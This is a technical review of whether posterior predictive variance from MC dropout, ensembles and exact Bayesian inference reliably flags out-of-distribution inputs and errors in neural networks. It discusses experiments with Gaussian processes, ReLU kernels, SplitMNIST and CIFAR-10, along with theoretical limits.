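In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested dropout on regression tasks with a gap in the training data. In one dimension, the true function was sin(4x) plus a random quadratic. The inputs ranged from −1.3 to 1.3, but none of the 15, 50 or 150 training points lay between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

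The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network both had wider 95% intervals where the data had a gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout variance was nearly constant across the whole range. Raising the noise standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the dropout variance by a similar amount everywhere.

In two dimensions, the training data lay outside a circle, and the function oscillated rapidly inside it. The Gaussian process variance rose inside the circle, but the dropout variance again stayed constant, even though the network's errors there were large. The Gaussian process had 500 training points and the network had 10,000, which gave them a similar fit. Their absolute variances are therefore not comparable, but each method's variance inside the circle can still be compared with its own variance outside.

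These experiments don't isolate the effect of dropout, because the dropout network used ReLUs and the Bayesian network used a smooth activation function. They also cover only one dropout rate. But the flat variance is consistent with what Foong and colleagues found across several depths.

Four dropout runs with different random seeds gave similarly flat variance, but their average predictions differed. Combining the runs gave higher variance in the hole and beyond the ends of the data, where the runs disagreed most. An ensemble without dropout resembled the two Bayesian references even more closely. These results are consistent with dropout exploring a single mode.

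### Too few ensemble members

A small ensemble can miss rare disagreement by chance, just as a small number of posterior draws can. If one training run in ten would give an unfamiliar input a different label, there is a 59% chance that a five-member ensemble includes no such run.

Average results can still be stable across ensemble sizes. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) varied the ensemble size from 2 to 50 on tabular data and found fairly stable uncertainty estimates. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) found that the epistemic estimate from four models generally did as well as the estimate from ten on a multiple-choice question task. Neither result shows that the variance for any particular input is reliable.

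If ten trained ensemble members are available, one can check whether five are enough without further training, because the ten form 252 different groups of five. One can compute the AUROC for each group and count the inputs whose variance exceeds the threshold in some groups but not in others. If there are many such inputs, the ensemble needs more than five members. If the groups give similar results but a separately trained ensemble gives different ones, something other than the number of members has changed.

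### Good calibration without OOD detection

Grefsrud and colleagues tested six algorithms on data for which they knew the true class probabilities. Each input was a point in the plane, and its class depended only on its distance r from the centre. In each class, r followed a gamma distribution. The shapes were 2 and 6 in dataset A, with scales of 5 and 3, and 2 and 4 in dataset B, with both scales equal to 3. Both classes were equally common, so dividing their densities gives the true odds of class 2:

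odds in dataset A = r⁴ exp(−2r/15) / 3,499

odds in dataset B = r² / 54

In dataset A, the probability of class 2 reaches 0.81 at a radius of 30, then falls to 0.04 at 100 and practically 0 at 700. In dataset B, it keeps rising, from 0.94 at 30 to 0.9999 at 700.

All six algorithms were fairly well calibrated on ID data (their estimated probabilities roughly matched the true frequencies). The next table gives their results at 130 OOD points with radii from 700 to 1,000. Uncertainty is the standard deviation of the class probability.

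| Algorithm | Probability of class 2 | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network ensemble | About 1 | About 0, with one noisy exception |
| Ensemble with conflictual loss | About 1 | About 0 |
| MC dropout | About 1 | About 0 |
| Evidential deep learning | About 1 in B, noisy around 0.9 in A | About 0 |
| Gaussian process | About 0.5 | High |
| Dirichlet process mixture | Near 0.5 with little data, then rising towards 1 | High |

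Evidential deep learning trains one network to output a distribution over class probabilities. The Dirichlet process mixture fits a joint distribution to the inputs and labels, so it also estimates how common each kind of input is. Conflictual loss, described below, is a way to make ensemble members disagree.

Far from the data, the neural networks had low uncertainty both in dataset B, where their predictions were right, and in dataset A, where they were wrong, so their uncertainty did not distinguish the two cases. The one exception was the ensemble trained on 5,000 points from dataset A, whose uncertainty was high but very noisy.

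Calibration on ID data could not reveal this failure because it averages over regions where data are common. In dataset A, a sample of 10,000 points contains on average fewer than one point beyond a radius of 60, so a model's predictions beyond that radius would hardly affect its calibration on a test set of that size.

Grefsrud and colleagues point out that ReLU networks become linear far from the data, so softmax pushes their probabilities towards 0 or 1 and can hide large differences between the logits of different posterior draws. Misleading variances may therefore come partly from the architecture as well as from the posterior approximation. Plotting the variances of both logits and probabilities along a line leading away from the data would help to separate the two causes. If only the logit variance rises, softmax is hiding the differences between draws.

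Some settings of network size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout rate gave higher OOD uncertainty, but mostly in networks that fit the ID data worse. The dropout rate made little difference except in the smallest networks. For the ordinary ensemble and dropout, average ID uncertainty fell with more training data, as it should, but both methods still failed to flag OOD points.

### The epistemic uncertainty hole

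Epistemic uncertainty should usually fall as training data grows, but Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that it sometimes rose. They measured it by mutual information rather than variance. With ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, average uncertainty on test images rose as the training set grew to about 1,000 images, then fell as it grew further. Uncertainty clearly separated errors from correct predictions only when the training set was large.

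They then varied the training-set size and the width of simpler networks, using ensembles of ten and MC dropout. On MNIST, uncertainty fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, it was unexpectedly low for large networks trained on few images. Fellaji and Pennerath call this the "epistemic uncertainty hole".

The hole affected OOD detection. House numbers had lower average uncertainty than CIFAR-10 images for two groups of CIFAR-10 networks, and the AUROC fell below 0.5 for both. One group was large networks trained on little data, where the hole was. The other was small networks trained on a lot of data, a result the researchers could not explain. Detection worked well for large networks trained on plenty of data. On MNIST, clothing had higher average uncertainty than digits at every size.

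The follow-up *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) proves that new data reduce mutual information on average under the exact posterior, and concludes that an increase must come from a poor approximation. But the proof averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, and real labels can be more surprising. Suppose a class probability is either 0.05 or 0.95, and the prior puts 95% probability on 0.05. The variance is 0.038. If the first observation belongs to the class, both values become equally probable and the variance rises to 0.20, even though the inference is exact.

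Their second requirement, that larger models have higher uncertainty, also depends on the prior. It holds in their linear regression example, where every added weight has the same prior variance. Foong and colleagues instead reduce the prior variance of each weight as the layers get wider, so that the network approaches a fixed Gaussian process. The exact posterior's uncertainty then need not keep growing with width.

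Conflictual loss is their proposed remedy. Each ensemble member gets a slight preference for a different class, as if one in every 21 training labels were a fake example of that class. On CIFAR-10, average uncertainty then fell in 98% of the steps to a larger training set, compared with 42% for an ordinary ensemble. It rose in every step to a larger network, compared with 15%. The effect on detection was much smaller. These AUROCs are averages over all network and training-set sizes:

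| Training data | OOD, ordinary | OOD, conflictual | Errors, ordinary | Errors, conflictual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.883 | 0.862 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| SVHN | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.826 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.691 | 0.742 | 0.748 | 0.741 |

OOD detection improved on two datasets, but error detection got worse on all three. The remedy also failed on the far OOD points of Grefsrud and colleagues, likely because the loss encourages disagreement only at the training inputs.

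Andreas Kirsch proposed a different explanation in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. If a wide network internally averages many smaller predictors, separately trained wide networks will agree more, because the average of M independent predictors with variance v has variance v/M. Kirsch showed the effect by dividing 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups and measuring disagreement between the groups' averages. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, mutual information on house numbers fell sharply and the AUROC fell modestly.

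When Kirsch repeated the MNIST experiment, wider networks again had lower mutual information, but their AUROC for detecting clothing images was slightly higher. Lower average uncertainty doesn't matter for flagging if the ranking of inputs stays the same. Researchers who retrain a model at several widths and training-set sizes should therefore plot the AUROC for errors and for each OOD set, as well as average uncertainty.

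Kirsch also recovered some of the lost disagreement by finding ten different subnetworks within one wide MNIST network. Their mutual information nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks, and their OOD detection approached that of an ensemble of narrower networks. But their predictive entropy was worse for detecting clothing than the entropy of the original single network. Kirsch says these results fit the averaging explanation but do not prove it.

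## Can variance fail even when the posterior is accurate?

More accurate inference removes approximation errors, but it doesn't guarantee high variance on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The exact posterior depends on the prior and the architecture, and these can make all its draws give similar predictions for an input far from the training data. D'Angelo and Henning tested this on problems where the posterior can be computed exactly.

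### Exact inference in infinitely wide networks

The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum over its hidden units. If the weights are independent under the prior, and their variance shrinks in proportion to the width of the layer, the central limit theorem makes this sum Gaussian as the width grows. An infinitely wide network is therefore a Gaussian process, and its kernel depends on the activation function. For regression with Gaussian noise, the exact posterior variance is

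variance at x = k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

The first term is the variance at x before any data. The sum over the training inputs xᵢ subtracts the reduction in variance due to the training data. The coefficients βᵢ(x) depend on the inputs and the noise level, but not on the labels.

With the distance-based kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²), the first term is 1 everywhere and each k(x, xᵢ) is a bump centred on a training input. The sum therefore resembles a kernel density estimate, and the variance is roughly a constant minus the density of the training data. D'Angelo and Henning consider this a principled reason to use the variance for OOD detection, but they found no such reason for the kernels of common networks.

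A network of ReLUs without biases shows the problem. Up to a constant factor, its kernel is

k(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ κ(θ), with κ(θ) = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. After one noise-free observation, the variance at x is ‖x‖²(1 − κ(θ)²), with θ now the angle between x and the observed input. Here are the variances after an observation at (1, 0), with ℓ = 1 for the distance-based kernel:

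| New input | Distance from (1, 0) | Distance-based kernel | ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.87, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| (0, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.009 |
| (3, 0) | 2.0 | 0.98 | 0 |

With the ReLU kernel, the closest input has the highest variance and the farthest has none. Tripling the input to a ReLU network without biases triples its output, so the value at (1, 0) determines the value at (3, 0). Adding biases makes the variance at (3, 0) nonzero, but the kernel still depends on the inputs' lengths and the angles between them instead of the distance between them.

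D'Angelo and Henning found similar behaviour in two dimensions. In one experiment, 50 training points lay in two concentric rings, leaving gaps at the centre and between the rings. The distance-based kernel gave high variance in both gaps, but the ReLU kernel did not. In another, the data formed two clusters, and the infinitely wide networks fit them well whether or not their variance increased away from the data.

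They then used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the weights of finite networks, and even at moderate widths the variance resembled that of the corresponding infinite network. When they treated the two clusters as classes, draws from a ReLU network also agreed in regions without data, in both their logits and their probabilities.

The prior on the weights also affects predictive uncertainty. On one-dimensional data, two Gaussian priors both led to a good fit but gave very different uncertainty away from the data. Only one of them scaled the weight variance with the network's width.

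### Exact inference on images

*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), an earlier version of this work, was limited to low-dimensional problems. The later paper adds SplitMNIST, which divides the ten MNIST digits into five pairs. For each pair, D'Angelo and Henning trained on 1,000 images and coded the two digits as −1 and 1 so that they could use the exact regression formula. The OOD inputs were the other eight digits or clothing images from FashionMNIST.

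With the ReLU kernel, they compared the clothing image with the lowest uncertainty to the in-distribution (ID) test image with the highest. The clothing image was much less uncertain. This proves that exact inference does not always rank OOD inputs higher, but it compares two extremes, and such a pair exists whenever the AUROC is below 1. The average AUROCs over the five pairs were much better than the example suggests:

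| Kernel | Test accuracy | Other digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based, ℓ = 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Distance-based, ℓ = 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Distance-based, ℓ = 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel detected clothing better than any distance-based kernel did. On other digits, the differences between kernels were smaller than the variation between pairs, except perhaps at ℓ = 1. So the theoretical argument shows that good detection isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't predict which kernel will do best on a particular OOD set.

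The ReLU kernel may have detected clothing well simply because clothing images have more bright pixels than digits, and the kernel's prior variance grows with the length of the input vector. If this explains the 0.995, a ReLU kernel trained on clothing could do much worse at detecting digits. A simple test would be to darken the clothing images until their vectors are as long as those of the digits.

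In these results, exact inference with a ReLU kernel avoided the reversal seen with Sketched Lanczos, which had an AUROC of 0.26 when a network trained on digits was given images of clothing. The comparison is loose because SplitMNIST uses two digits at a time and a regression model, but it suggests that a ReLU architecture doesn't by itself cause the reversal.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of similarity between images. D'Angelo and Henning found that a small ℓ gave some ID test images high variance, while a large ℓ gave some OOD images low variance. No intermediate value fixes this, because some OOD images are closer to the training images than some ID test images are.

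### When better predictions mean lower variance

A good prior can make the variance less useful for OOD detection. D'Angelo and Henning fitted noisy observations of a sine wave at inputs between 0 and 12.5. They compared the distance-based kernel with a periodic one, which builds in the knowledge that the function repeats.

The periodic kernel had about half the squared error on test data, 0.014 against 0.029, and the data were more probable under it. But it kept the variance low far outside the training range, because the observed cycles determine the later ones. Choosing the kernel that best explained the data would therefore have produced the worse OOD detector.

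Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the variance is used to flag. If the function really is periodic, confident predictions at an input of 100 are justified, so low variance is appropriate for flagging likely errors but not for flagging unfamiliar inputs. If the periodicity ends at 12.5, the low variance is wrong for both purposes, and no data from inside the range can reveal the problem.

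A similar conflict arises in image classification. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that engineers design networks and augment training data to keep predictions the same when, for example, an object moves within the picture. If every draw from the posterior has this invariance, the variance also stays the same and can't reveal the change.

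### Confident extrapolation by ReLU classifiers

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, explain why ReLU classifiers can remain confident arbitrarily far from the data. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

f(x) = Vx + a

If one feature keeps growing while the others stay fixed, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves, where the logits change at a constant rate. Softmax saturates, so the probabilities settle at fixed values. Ulmer and Cinà prove that common uncertainty scores also approach a fixed level, and they extend this result to variational inference and ensembles. Their proof assumes that V has no zero entries, so every feature affects every logit.

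Suppose three draws of a two-class network have logit differences of x, 2x and 3x. At x = 1, the three probabilities are 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, with a variance of 0.0085. At x = 10, the variance of the logit differences is a hundred times larger, but all three probabilities are almost exactly 1 and their variance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

However, a fixed level need not be a low one. If the third draw had a logit difference of −x, its probability would approach 0 while the others approached 1, and the variance would approach 0.22. In general, if a share q of the posterior ends up favouring the first class in some direction, then

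limit of the variance = q(1 − q)

So variance far from the data is near zero only where nearly all posterior draws predict the same class. This can happen when a feature separates the classes in the training data, since most draws then have slopes of the same sign along that feature. Hidden units that switch on only beyond the data could still reverse the slope in some draws, because the training labels do not constrain them. How often this happens depends on the prior.

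The same limit applies to the exact posterior, so better inference can't make the variance keep rising with distance, though it may change q. The networks of Grefsrud and colleagues had almost no uncertainty at radii of 700 to 1,000, which fits the unanimous case. But those networks used approximate inference, so we can't tell from them what q would be under exact inference.

Ulmer and Cinà note an exception at decision boundaries, which can extend far from the data and remain uncertain. Their result matters most for unbounded features, such as some laboratory measurements. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an unfamiliar photograph may never come close to the extreme values the result describes.

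### Label uncertainty and unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues object more broadly that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels is right, whereas OOD detection requires determining whether the input came from a different distribution. A network can learn to distinguish cars from trucks without learning what sets a dog apart from both. If the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the network will classify it as a truck with high confidence.

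They observed this with a small network trained on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10. Its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on trucks. On ImageNet, several larger networks could barely distinguish in-distribution images from pictures of striped textures.

The opposite error happens when an ID image is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so more than one label is right. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images. They found that common scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from new classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

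This experiment tested scores based on a single network's logits, such as the maximum probability, and did not test posterior variance. Variance should handle ambiguous images better, because it stays low when the posterior draws agree that several labels are plausible. This advantage may be smaller in practice, because small differences in logits between draws change the probabilities most near 0.5. Repeating the test with the variance from an ensemble would show how much of the advantage remains.

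Variance may not flag the dog as out-of-distribution. If training on labeled cars and trucks leads every network drawn from the posterior to rely on the same features, they will all classify the dog as a truck. The networks will disagree only if the posterior includes some that use different features, and the training labels don't guarantee that.

Even a variance that tracked the training density perfectly would not be the best detector for every OOD set. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. Ranking inputs by how improbable they are under the ID distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86, while ranking them from highest to lowest value gives 0.92. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the AUROC would stay at 0.86 for the first ranking but fall to 0.08 for the second. Density is therefore the safer choice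 for someone who doesn't know what kind of OOD input to expect.

### What happens as the training set grows

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty can't be the right quantity for OOD detection because it vanishes with enough ID data, while OOD inputs still exist. They tested this with a last-layer Laplace approximation, using a linear layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks from the fixed features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a network with a single set of weights.

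Their score was the maximum averaged probability, not the variance. Averaging over weights lowers the confidence on inputs with high logit variance. For example, a mean logit difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 if all the draws agree, but an average of about 0.85 if the logit variance is 0.8. As the posterior contracts, this reduction disappears and only the ordinary confidence remains.

Ranking by the variance itself can survive contraction. Suppose that ID inputs vary along one feature and OOD inputs along another, each weight has a prior precision of 1, and each training example adds 0.25 to the precision of the first weight but only 0.0025 to that of the second. The logit variances for inputs of length 1 are then:

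| Training examples | ID variance | OOD variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.80 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.038 | 96 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000004 | 0.0004 | 100 |

The OOD variance falls by a factor of 2,000, but ranking inputs by variance still separates the two kinds equally well. A threshold of 0.1 works with 100 training examples but flags nothing with 10,000, so the user has to reset it whenever the training set grows. The variance of probabilities is less robust, because it also depends on how confident the average prediction is. Plotting the AUROC of the logit variance against training set size in the experiment by Li and colleagues would test this directly.

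Whether the variance vanishes, and how fast, depends on the model. A linear layer on fixed features has few weights, and data that vary in every feature eventually determine all of them. With the distance-based kernel, the variance far from the data stays close to its prior value for any realistic number of examples from one region, and vanishes only in the limit of infinite data.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which the variance does not vanish as the training set grows. It has two regions, A and B. Labels in A are coin flips. In B, either every label is 0 or every label is 1, with equal prior probability. All the training data come from A and contain no information about B, so the variance of the class probability in B stays at 0.25. A single observation from B would reduce it to zero.

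Here the exact posterior is an ideal OOD detector, because variance is zero in A and stays at its maximum in B. The guarantee weakens if the training data occasionally include B. If each of n training examples comes from B with probability η, the expected variance in B is 0.25(1 − η)ⁿ. For η = 0.001, this is 0.09 after 1,000 examples and 0.00001 after 10,000. By then the training data almost certainly include examples from B, so flagging this rare region requires a signal other than variance.

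Li and colleagues advise particular caution with epistemic uncertainty when ID data are plentiful, which suggests that epistemic uncertainty may be more useful with small training sets, but the evidence is mixed. In Raina and Schmah's experiments, mutual information beat an ordinary network after training on a few digits, but not after training on a small set of CIFAR-10 photographs. A small training set leaves more room for disagreement, but it doesn't make the disagreement larger on OOD inputs than on ID ones. It also raises the variance on ordinary test images, so the flag has to separate OOD inputs from ID inputs that are themselves more uncertain.

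### Priors and features that respect distance

One response is to choose a network whose variance does depend on distance from the data. D'Angelo and Henning show that wide networks with cosine activations have nearly the same kernel as the distance-based Gaussian process, and that networks of radial basis functions, whose hidden units respond only near a centre, can come close to it. In two dimensions, both networks gave high variance away from the data, but the radial network's variance fell again far from the origin.

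This solves the problem in low dimensions but does little for images, where the distances are still between pixel values. On SplitMNIST, three versions of the cosine network had AUROCs of 0.880 to 0.895 on other digits, compared with 0.884 for the ReLU network. On clothing, all three did slightly worse than the ReLU network.

Other researchers design a prior over functions and then find a prior over weights that matches it. These methods enforce the match on a chosen set of inputs, and outside that set the functions may behave in ways the designer did not intend. D'Angelo and Henning compare choosing the set to training on OOD data, because the designer has to anticipate where the OOD inputs will be.

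Measuring distance between learned features instead of pixels could help, because features reflect what is in the image, but a network can discard the differences that distinguish new inputs from its training data. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and a standard feature distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. A last-layer posterior would have the same difficulty, because it gives inputs with identical features identical variances.

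To estimate how much information the features contain for telling ID and OOD images apart, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both. On ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was below 0.95 even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. They call the gap from a perfect score of 1 irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might close part of it.

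Most of the remaining loss for vision transformers came from features that were irrelevant to the OOD set. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the feature distance by more than 0.10 on average. However, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Choosing the best directions requires knowing the OOD set in advance, so this method doesn't help when the OOD inputs are unknown.

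Distance-aware features address the objection about ReLU kernels, and larger pretrained networks make the features more informative. With either, a new kind of input may still differ from the training data only in features the network has discarded.

### Flagging likely errors instead

The objection about label uncertainty is much weaker if the aim is to find misclassified ID inputs. The user then needs to know how uncertain the label is, so it is reasonable to flag an ambiguous photograph of a desk and a laptop.

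But this reply supports averaging over the posterior more than using its variance. An accurate posterior under a good model should give accurate averaged probabilities, which already provide the best ranking of likely errors. Variance is more useful when the averages are unreliable or when some errors matter more than others, as in the retinal task of Toure and Stephens.

For some OOD inputs, too, the aim is to flag errors. Li and colleagues argue that for mild shifts, such as scans from another hospital, users often want the network to generalise well rather than report the shift. Low variance on such a scan is fine if the diagnosis is right. But every prediction on an input from a new class is wrong, so the original objection applies fully there.

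### Does disagreement measure epistemic uncertainty?

Several recent papers question whether predictive variance measures epistemic uncertainty in the first place. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026) distinguishes two definitions. One is the spread between models fitted to different datasets. The other is reducible error, the average squared distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the true ones. They are related by

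reducible error = squared bias + spread

Predictive variance doesn't measure error that all the models share. Suppose the true probabilities of two classes are 0.5 and 0.5, but every refitted model predicts 0.9 and 0.1. The variance across models is zero, while the reducible error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

*Position* (2025), a paper on gaps in current estimates of epistemic uncertainty, finds that regularisation can cause substantial bias even when the model can represent the true function. A prior has a similar effect to regularisation, so an exact posterior can also be biased. With the periodic kernel, for example, all the draws would continue the cycle even if the true function stopped repeating outside the training range. They would agree because of the prior.

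Young objects to a different assumption, that epistemic uncertainty is whatever more data can remove. In the example with two regions, the uncertainty about B is epistemic according to mutual information, the usual measure, but no amount of data from A reduces it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind would remove and a part that requires data from elsewhere. Variance remains just as useful for flagging inputs, but collecting more examples from the existing source may not help with the flagged ones.

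Young also shows that the part requiring other data can grow as ordinary training data accumulate. In a Gaussian process example with two candidate kernels, it rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 examples to 0.0145 with 32. This part covers only uncertainty about which kernel is right. The posterior variance of the function also includes uncertainty about its values under each kernel, so the two can move in opposite directions.

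Ensembles can lose nearly all of the relevant disagreement. In a noisy version of the two-region example, the class probability in B is either 0.1 or 0.9, which gives a variance of 0.16 and a mutual information of 0.37 nats. A network trained across many such problems does best by predicting 0.5, because it has no information about which case applies. When Young trained ensembles of eight networks this way, their mutual information fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because each network had learned the correct average prediction.

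An ordinary deep ensemble trains on one dataset, where many solutions may fit. For that case, Young analyses a linear model with more weights than examples. Training leaves some directions of weight space at their random starting values. If the starting weights have standard deviation α and the prior has standard deviation τ, then

ensemble variance = (α / τ)² × exact posterior variance

With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, the ensemble's variance is 100 times too small. But the factor is the same for every input, so in this model the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the posterior does. The variance is therefore unreliable as an absolute measure of uncertainty, but using it to flag inputs is less affected if the threshold is chosen suitably.

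*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) examines the opposite mismatch, in which the weights remain uncertain although the predictions agree. A ReLU unit can be split into two units that share its contribution in any proportion without changing the network's output. No amount of data can determine that proportion, so the posterior over the weights stays spread out. In experiments with 64 to 16,384 examples, the predictive variance vanished as the dataset grew, while the total variance of the weights stayed constant.

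Anyone interpreting individual weights needs to account for that remaining uncertainty. It is harmless for flagging inputs, because different weights that compute the same function give the same predictions. A wide posterior over the weights is therefore not evidence of high predictive variance on unfamiliar inputs. Rügamer notes that working with functions instead of weights largely avoids the problem.

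### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Good separation in these studies does not guarantee security, because the AUROCs were measured on inputs that nobody selected to defeat the flag. An adversary may choose inputs with low variance, and the clothing images with low uncertainty under exact inference show that such inputs can exist even when the posterior is accurate. If a flag catches 99% of a natural OOD set, the missed 1% may matter little in ordinary use, but an adversary needs only inputs like those.
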